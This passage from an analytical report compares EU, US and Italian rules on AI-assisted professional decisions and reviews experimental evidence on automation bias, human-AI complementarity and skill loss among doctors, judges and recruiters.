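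A system becomes high-risk when it analyses the facts of a case, picks out the relevant laws and precedents and suggests how they apply. A judge who searches for "family maintenance" gets a list of cases on that subject. If she instead enters the facts and the system gives her five precedents with an explanation of each, that selection is already part of the legal argument, and she may never see a sixth precedent that supports the opposite conclusion. The Commission allows no exemption for such a system because it influences the decision.

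A modern search tool can blur this distinction, since a judge may type three paragraphs of facts into the search box of an exempt database. The Commission holds that classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the tool, not on the circumstances in which a judge uses it. A provider could exploit this by describing its product as a search engine while knowing that judges enter case facts into it. The rules on misleading product descriptions should cover the clearer cases.

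A system that analyses the submissions, identifies the applicable law and drafts the judgment is high-risk, even if a judge reviews and signs the draft. The same is true of a system that drafts small claims decisions or uncontested payment orders. The Commission also uses the example of a system for repetitive cases to show why a system's modules are assessed together. Extracting and grouping the facts of each claim would be preparatory if a tool did nothing else, but this system also finds similar decisions and proposes text for the new one.

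Who uses the system matters as well as the task. Software that lawyers use to prepare their own filings is outside this listed use, even if it selects precedents based on the facts and writes the whole argument. A court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, but a party's own expert is not. The same program could therefore be high-risk when its provider sells it to courts and unregulated by this part of the Act when the provider sells it to law firms, even though a judge may adopt the firm's argument word for word.

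### Clinical software in the United States

American law gives a doctor's ability to check the software a much larger role. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some clinical decision software out of the definition of a medical device, which means that its developer doesn't need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The software must meet four conditions:

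1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

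A program that compares a patient's record with a published guideline, recommends an antibiotic and shows the doctor the relevant passage could qualify for this exemption. The tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans can't, because it analyses an image. Even if the radiologist expertly checks every mark against the scan, her independence matters only if the software first meets the condition about images. Software for patients doesn't qualify either, because Congress expected professionals to do the checking.

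The FDA explains the conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. It expects developers to describe in plain language the software's purpose, the data it uses, how its method works and how well it performed in validation. It doesn't accept that a professional can independently review a recommendation in an emergency that leaves no time for it. This approach to human review is more realistic than a rule that only requires someone to be present.

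The 2026 revision also loosened one part of the test. Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer professionals options rather than one specific answer. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to invent bad alternatives to fill out a list. But a doctor may see a single answer in the cases where the developer is most confident, when she may also be least inclined to look further.

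The FDA can enforce the boundary by treating software as an unauthorised medical device and sending its developer a warning letter or asking a court to stop sales. It can also bring exempt software back under regulation by formal order if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But developers judge for themselves whether they qualify and don't have to register the exemption, so the FDA may not know a product exists. The EU's public database is better in this respect.

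A developer could fairly easily evade the statutory condition by putting a "show evidence" button next to each recommendation and selling the software to a clinic whose doctors have no time to press it. The condition concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, not how often doctors review anything. Software built on a language model can also produce a plausible list of references that had little to do with how it reached its answer, so a doctor could check every reference and still not have reviewed the basis of the recommendation.

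The EU has no equivalent for such products. The Article 6(3) exemption covers only the uses listed in Annex III, not AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under EU device law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment has usually needed an outside assessment, and that requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The antibiotic program could therefore be unregulated as a device in the United States but high-risk in the EU, even if doctors in both places used it to read the same guideline.

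### Italy's limit on professionals

Italy's national AI law, Law 132/2025, took effect in October 2025. Under Article 13, members of the intellectual professions, such as lawyers, accountants and engineers, may use AI only for instrumental and supporting activities, and human intellectual work must prevail in the service they provide. They must also tell clients, in clear and simple language, which AI systems they use. The law turns the usual promise that AI supports professionals rather than replacing them into a legal duty for the professional, not for the company that sells the software.

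The duty has no unit for comparing human work with the machine's. Suppose a lawyer who would need five hours to draft a contract has an AI system draft it in two minutes, then spends twenty minutes correcting it. Human work prevails if one counts minutes, but almost every sentence came from the machine. One could instead ask who made the important choices, such as which risks the client should accept. That seems closest to the purpose of the rule, but it would be difficult to prove afterwards, particularly if the lawyer kept no record of what she considered.

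Article 13 sets no penalty of its own, but a professional body could discipline a member who ignored it, and a client could rely on it in a dispute over fees or negligence. The duty to inform clients may help, because a client who knows about the AI can ask what the professional did. But professionals could easily reduce the duty to a formality by putting a standard paragraph in every engagement letter, and most clients will probably ask only when something has gone wrong.

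Article 15 of the same law sets a firmer rule for courts. It reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. This makes binding in Italy much of what recital 61 of the AI Act only explains. A drafting tool for Italian judges would be high-risk under the AI Act, and a judge who adopted its reasoning without deciding the case herself would breach Italian law. An appeal court could detect a false citation in her judgment more easily than a sound paragraph she had never thought about.

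### Purpose, influence and independence

| Rule | What decides | Who judges first | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses | The intended use, then the task's influence on decisions | The provider, which must register an exemption | Describing a recommendation as preparation |
| US clinical software exemption | The kind of data, then whether a professional can review the basis | The developer, without registration | Showing reasons that nobody has time to read |
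| Italy, Article 13 | Whether human intellectual work prevails | The professional | Signing a machine's draft after a quick look |

Under the AI Act, whether a system falls under a listed use depends on its purpose, and most arguments about the exemption depend on how much the system influences the result. The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores also depended on influence, but the court looked at how banks behaved, while the Commission looks mainly at what the provider intends. The Commission's approach makes the Act easier to apply before a product is on sale, but it also makes the classification less sensitive to how people later use the system, such as when judges begin to treat an exempt search engine's top result as the answer.

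The Act gives less weight to the reviewer's independence. Independence matters in condition (c), which requires proper human review, and less directly in condition (b), which requires the person to have finished her work before the system processes it. American law makes independence central to its exemption but tests whether the software makes review possible. Italian law comes closest to testing what the person did, but it provides the weakest means of checking.

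A company that sells hiring software in the EU would have a better chance of exemption by changing its product than by changing how it describes it. If the program only sorted applications by vacancy and returned incomplete forms, the company would have a good case. But the recruiter would then have to read all two thousand applications herself, which is the work her employer bought the software to avoid.

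## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of AI systems

A person who reviews an AI system's outputs can correct its mistakes, but she can also overrule it when it is right. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

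If a reviewer corrects 40 percent of an AI system's wrong outputs and wrongly changes 2 percent of its correct ones (both figures are invented), whether she reduces the total number of errors depends on how often the AI is wrong.

| In 1,000 cases | AI wrong in 5% | AI wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors she fixes | 20 | 4 |
| Errors she adds | 19 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 49 | about 26 |

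The reviewer performs equally well in both columns. Her review barely reduces the number of errors with the worse AI and more than doubles it with the better one. In the second column, she would reduce errors only if she overrode fewer than about 4 of the 990 correct outputs.

The table assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that all errors are equally bad, and that *h* and *f* stay the same when the AI improves. The second assumption is often false. With the better AI, review would still be worthwhile if each error she fixes is more than five times as harmful as each one she adds. That could easily be true if she fixes missed brain bleeds and adds unnecessary second scans. The third assumption is doubtful too, because people may trust a better system more, which would lower both *h* and *f*.

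An *h* of 40 percent is also harder to reach than it sounds. Gaube and colleagues point out that error detection depends on how easy the errors are to detect, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well her interventions work. If she notices 70 percent of the wrong outputs, acts on 80 percent of those, and finds the right answer in 70 percent of the cases where she acts, *h* is only 39 percent.

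The condition is met exactly when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are improvements, not counting those that replace one wrong answer with another. An employer could therefore test it without knowing the AI's error rate, by having someone independent re-examine a sample of overrides. This would show whether the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces, but not how many she misses.

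### Experts in experiments

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced the best-known figures on automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

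The last column below applies the radiologists' success rates to 100 mammograms, assuming the AI gets 30 wrong, the same proportion as in the experiment's last 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors per 100 after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29 |

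Without any review there would have been 30 errors. The very experienced radiologists therefore roughly broke even, and the others made things worse. People usually cite this experiment for the collapse in the middle column, but the first column matters as much, because radiologists gave the wrong rating to about a fifth of the mammograms even when the suggestion was right. (Some of these may be reasonable disagreements, since a rating on this scale involves judgment.)

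*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a larger simulation with a similar result. In it, correct AI advice greatly improved the decisions of 223 health professionals, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

Wrong suggestions from a language model can also mislead doctors, even when consulting it is optional. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers put serious clinical errors into the suggestions available to one group, while the other group's suggestions were error-free. About 70 percent of the participants looked at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When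 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

#### Recruiters and bankers

Human oversight can fail for reasons other than too much trust in the AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between the two applicants in each of twelve pairs. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding numbers and played a game that involved repaying a loan. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower they chose had repaid more.

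A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" program that favoured men and Germans. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either program. But when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time.

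The professionals followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, those who used the fair program favoured neither sex, and those who used the discriminatory program favoured men. The researchers had warned the last group that the program took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This suggests that keeping overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 provides, may not be enough if a provider relies on awareness alone.

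The professionals' own preferences also affected whom they chose, whether or not they used a program, and to the same degree. Gaudeul and colleagues link this to earlier work, including a 2023 paper by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc on public-sector decisions, which suggests that people rely on AI selectively, when it supports what they already believe. If a recruiter overrides only the rankings she dislikes, she will still look like an active overseer in the records.

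Thirteen participants later joined interviews and workshops, where they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and were concerned that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's. They put their company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. That seems right for people who judge one pair of applicants at a time, but the experiment did not test an independent review of the overall pattern of decisions.

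### Judges and doctors at work

Participants in an experiment harm nobody by accepting a bad suggestion. They can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, and they know that someone is watching. Experts at work have more information and more to lose, but also a queue of cases. These differences apply even to the studies of radiologists and recruiters above, because the professionals in them were doing artificial tasks.

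Bail decisions in American courts are one of the few settings where researchers have run randomised trials on real cases. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant or demand cash bail. Many courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a points formula that rates the risk of missed court dates and new crimes from the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation.

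In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah, where chance determined whether the judge saw the assessment. Judges worked from files, without a hearing. In 52.7 percent of the cases where judges did not see the assessment, it favoured release but they demanded cash bail, compared with 46.1 percent of the cases where they did see it. Judges went against about 80 percent of the assessment's recommendations for release when they did not see them, and about 72 percent when they did.

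These judges clearly did not defer to the assessment, but it is much harder to tell whether they were right. When a judge demands bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released without it, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Among cases decided without the assessment, 14 percent of defendants who had to post bail when the assessment favored release without it were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8 percent of those for whom the judge and the assessment both favored release without bail. Perhaps the judges noticed something in the police officer's statement that the formula does not include. But bail, or time in jail for defendants who could not post it, may also have changed what they did afterwards.

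Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked around part of this problem using 1,891 cases from a similar trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They counted it as an error to release someone who would go on to offend or miss court, or to demand bail from someone who would not. Because the trial randomly assigned the cases in which the judge saw the assessment, they could estimate how much it changed the error rate without knowing the rate itself. They could also set limits on how well the assessment would have done alone.

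The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when she had not seen it and about 25 percent when she had, but the error rate did not improve. The assessment alone would have done significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have demanded bail from too many people who posed no risk. This is good evidence for letting a person overrule a machine, but much weaker evidence for showing her the machine's advice, because she decided just as well without it.

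The assessment was harsher than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin and milder than the judges' decisions in Utah, so even one tool's results may not carry over from one court to another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the field in *Man and Machine* and conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that there is little evidence on when judges' overrides help.

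The tools are not very good predictors either. The six pretrial tools in one earlier review scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When *e* is that high, an ordinary reviewer can improve on the machine fairly easily, so the Wisconsin result is weak evidence of how someone would do when reviewing a much more accurate system.

Evidence from hospitals is less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real care. The researchers checked whether physicians copied the language model's assessments into their notes by trying to tell which notes came from physicians who had used the chatbot. They did hardly better than chance, which counts against the worry that busy doctors will adopt what a model writes. But the notes could look alike whether or not the doctors caught the model's errors, so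 the result doesn't estimate *h*.

Human review clearly works for some tasks. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent in medical notes dictated to speech-recognition software. Errors were common, and many would have looked wrong on the page, such as a drug name that made no sense in its sentence. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Review also takes time. In a simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, which would be an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees twenty patients.

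### Which remedies help

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they can see the AI's reasoning. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from GPT-4, a model far weaker than those available now, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

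| Format | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 25–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five | 63–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 12.2 points |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues think it helped radiologists judge whether to trust the model. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors. Part of the gain probably came from the model itself, which was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 percent when it did not. The advantage remained after adjusting for whether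 the model's answers were correct, perhaps because radiologists accepted more of its right answers.

The result for lists is more worrying, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

GPT-4 alone still did better than every group of radiologists. With step-by-step reasoning, it was right in 16 of the 20 cases. Radiologists rejected between 6 and 9 percent of its right answers, or about one to one and a half cases each. Since they scored lower than the model, they must have corrected fewer of its four wrong answers than the number of right answers they rejected. They therefore replaced at most about 37 percent of the wrong diagnoses with the right one, although they rejected about 70 percent. Rejecting a wrong answer is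 useful if it leads to another test, but it doesn't by itself give the patient a diagnosis.

The price of step-by-step reasoning was about 190 words to read for each case instead of about 60.

**Confidence displays.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families and shown with a coloured traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

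This is probably the most promising of the remedies, and it should take little of physicians' time, though someone has to run three more models for every case. It may work less well in practice than in the trial, because researchers inserted the errors by hand, and other models may recognise a planted error more easily than a mistake they would make themselves. If all three share the mistake, the physician gets a green light on a wrong answer. The outcome was also a single score for all six cases, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from catching more errors or from rejecting fewer sound recommendations.

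AI can still mislead reviewers who judge a case before seeing its answer. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases alone and then again with AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them, mostly those who had done badly alone, and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as influential, so they apparently couldn't tell when it had misled them. Judging first may still have protected other students, but every student did it, so there was no comparison group.

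Having reviewers form a view before they see the AI's suggestion may also have a drawback besides the time it takes. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic aids in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a view, but had little effect afterwards. Doctors who have already made up their minds may resist good advice as well as bad, so judging first would be sensible when a tool is often wrong but a poor choice when it is nearly always right.

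**Training and experience.** ChatGPT's errors still affected the 44 physicians who had taken the 20-hour AI course, but there was no untrained group to show how much the course helped. Knowledge of the subject seems to help more reliably than knowledge of AI. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong mammogram ratings more than twice as often as beginners. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern among radiology residents who judged written breast-imaging cases, where those with more training were much less prone to automation bias. There were only about 20 residents, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. This kind of expertise takes years of practice, so employers can't add it shortly before they start using a system.

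Nobody can check a file properly in three seconds, but giving reviewers more time may not be enough. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper limit on how long radiologists could spend, but the radiologists followed at least a quarter of the wrong diagnoses, though they may not have used the time. A fair test would give some reviewers five minutes per case and others one minute, then count the errors each group caught. There seems to be little evidence of this kind from professionals who review AI.

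**Planted errors.** The same is true of known errors slipped into a reviewer's work, as in X-ray screening. An employer could at least use them to measure *h* in the kind of experiment Langer and colleagues propose, but would need a fair number of them. If a recruiter finds 8 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 60 percent. If she finds 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33 to 47 percent.

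### Rare errors and fluent text

The AI was wrong in 30 percent of the later mammograms, in 20 to 35 percent of Spitzer and colleagues' cases, depending on the format, and in half of the cases in the traffic-light trial. Researchers need errors to study, and a trial with one error in a hundred cases would take far more of doctors' time. But a hospital should not be using a tool that is wrong half the time. When *e* is 50 percent, review helps whenever *h* is larger than *f*, but when *e* is 1 percent, *h* has to be more than 99 times as large as *f*.

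A remedy that helps reviewers catch more of an AI's errors can still do harm if it also leads them to override more correct outputs. Suppose a stern warning raises the share of errors that the hypothetical reviewer corrects from 40 to 60 percent. If the AI is wrong in 1 percent of 1,000 cases, she corrects two more errors. But if the warning also makes her suspicious enough to override one more correct output in every hundred, she introduces about ten new errors. An experiment that reports only how many errors people caught can therefore make a harmful remedy look successful.

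Rare errors probably lower *h* as well. A reviewer who handles 100 cases a day would see only one error a day and get little practice in recognising errors. After months of good outputs, she may reasonably conclude that her disagreements with the AI are usually her own mistakes. If she then accepts every output, her review neither fixes errors nor adds any, but her employer still pays for it.

She could do better by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose the system marks 100 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain, and these contain 6 of its 10 errors. If she reviews only those, and *h* and *f* stay the same, she leaves between 9 and 10 errors instead of 26. She also has ten times as long for each case, and if that raises *h* to 70 percent, she leaves about 8. But this arrangement depends on the system marking its errors as uncertain. She never sees the other four errors, so someone still needs to check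 a random sample of the 900 unmarked cases.

Language models also change the reviewer's task because they write text instead of giving a score. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but the studies it reviews did not test this directly. Other reasons to expect reviewers to miss errors are better supported. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A long text also contains more to verify. If a clinical summary makes 30 statements, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 26 percent.

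A summary can't simply be classed as right or wrong, because a reviewer can correct one statement in it and miss another. Some statements are easy to check, such as a citation that a lawyer can look up, but a plausible chain of reasoning may take an expert as long to check as to produce.

Spitzer and colleagues found signs that radiologists were not checking the reasoning closely. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis, radiologists agreed with it in 90.8 percent of cases if its step-by-step explanation was correct and in 94 percent if the explanation was faulty. They may have recognised the right diagnosis and ignored the explanation. That does no harm in an experiment that scores only the diagnosis, but in a hospital the faulty explanation could go into the patient's record, and the next doctor might treat the patient based on it.

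## Whether experts do better with AI and keep their skills

A doctor who misses some of an AI's errors may still make better decisions with the AI than without it. Researchers use two standards to judge whether AI helps. The first is whether a person does better with AI than alone. The stricter standard, complementarity, is whether the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

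In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55 percent of the time and an AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69 percent of the time. People with AI help therefore met the first standard, doing better than people alone, but failed the second, doing better than the AI alone.

The first standard is the useful one if a person must make the decision anyway, for example because the law requires it. The second matters when someone claims, as the American Medical Association did in 2018, that keeping a person involved makes the results more accurate.

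### What hundreds of experiments show

The hotel reviews come from one of the 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many tested several conditions, so they yielded 370 effect sizes. To compare tasks scored on different scales, the meta-analysis used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. A positive *g* means that the pair did better.

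| The pair compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

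On average, then, AI helped people, but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In decision tasks, which supplied about 85 percent of the effect sizes, people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced open-ended work, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks involve a lot of routine filling-in that people can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say.

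The last two rows of the table matter most for oversight. The researchers who tested people on hotel reviews also asked them to identify birds in photographs. The AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would be right about 95 percent of the time on birds and 88 percent on hotel reviews. People and AI together could therefore have done better than either alone on both tasks, but only the people identifying birds could tell well enough which answer to believe.

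In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision. This partly explains why a person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. If the person is much worse at the task than the AI, ignoring some of its good advice is enough to bring the pair's performance below the AI's.

The AI systems were mostly older ones that classified or predicted things rather than generating text. Many participants were students or people paid to do tasks online. The comparison is also a little harsh, because an employer may not know in advance whether its staff or the AI will do better. Pairing them may then be sensible, even if the pair only comes close to the better of the two.

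Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, this time using AI agents to search for the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included a result for AI alone. In those, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

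The update draws on almost entirely different studies and a different kind of AI, so its agreement with the earlier result is fairly strong evidence. The update's weakest point is probably its use of AI to read the papers. The three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent, built on another company's model, made the same decision about whether to include a full paper 83 percent of the time. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits over people working alone, which can be a sign that small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished.

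Pairs did better by both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance, far too few to support a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, explanations from the AI were also associated with a larger gain over people alone, though they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test in future experiments, because studies that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

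### Trials with doctors

The strongest evidence that experts do better with AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them.

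*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers and standard screening caught 73.8 percent, and both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Doctors diagnosed slightly fewer cancers between screening rounds among women screened with AI, 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20 percent higher, and it did.

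The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If every mammogram would otherwise have had two readings, nearly nine in ten had only one. The AI therefore helped the first radiologist and usually replaced the second. MASAI is good evidence for the first standard and for dividing the work, but poor evidence that AI doesn't replace experts. It can't test the second standard because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

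A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues had a much less encouraging result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of them could consult GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the physicians, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

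Access to AI alone may not be enough. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, changed how doctors and AI worked together. 70 clinicians and a GPT-based system assessed the cases independently, and the system then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 percent for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. The trial clearly succeeded by the first standard, but there is no sign that the clinicians added to the AI's accuracy.

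Other results mostly fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed trials of language models and found no consistent advantage for clinicians with AI over AI alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, concludes that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that clinicians and AI rarely achieve full complementarity.

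That review, like the research on diagnostic aids that Spitzer and colleagues cite, found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, but juniors are also more easily misled by wrong advice.

AI can make doctors more accurate but also more confident when they are wrong. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), 76 physicians completed a randomised trial on rare diseases. Those with a specialised model got 49 percent of diagnoses right, significantly more than those who could only search the internet. But when physicians with the model were wrong, they expressed high or very high confidence 66 percent of the time, more often than the other group. A colleague who relies on a doctor's doubts to decide which cases to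 review would therefore get less warning of errors.

In the trials based on written cases, the "AI alone" results also somewhat overstate what the AI can do by itself, because somebody had already examined the patient, asked the questions and decided which details to write down. In a clinic, a person or another system would have to do all of that. This is less of a problem with mammograms, because the image is most of what the radiologist has to go on.

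### The colonoscopy studies

Doctors may get worse at working without AI even if it improves their results while they use it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. As part of a larger trial, the centres used it on some days and not on others.

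*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after an AI tool was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies (226 of 795) before the introduction and 22.4 percent (145 of 648) after it. This drop in the adenoma detection rate was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

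In the same months, doctors using the AI tool found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. AI seems to add about three percentage points to the 22.4 percent they achieved without it, but the result is no improvement over the 28.4 percent they had achieved before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may also have made doctors in earlier randomised trials worse at unassisted examinations, which could explain part of the benefit those trials found. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, replies that this explanation is hard to support without looking closely at how each trial worked.

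The Polish study has serious limits. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to become used to AI, so other changes that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important omission.

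The patients also differed, but not all of the differences would explain the drop. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, so part of the drop could be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, and these matter more for cancer.

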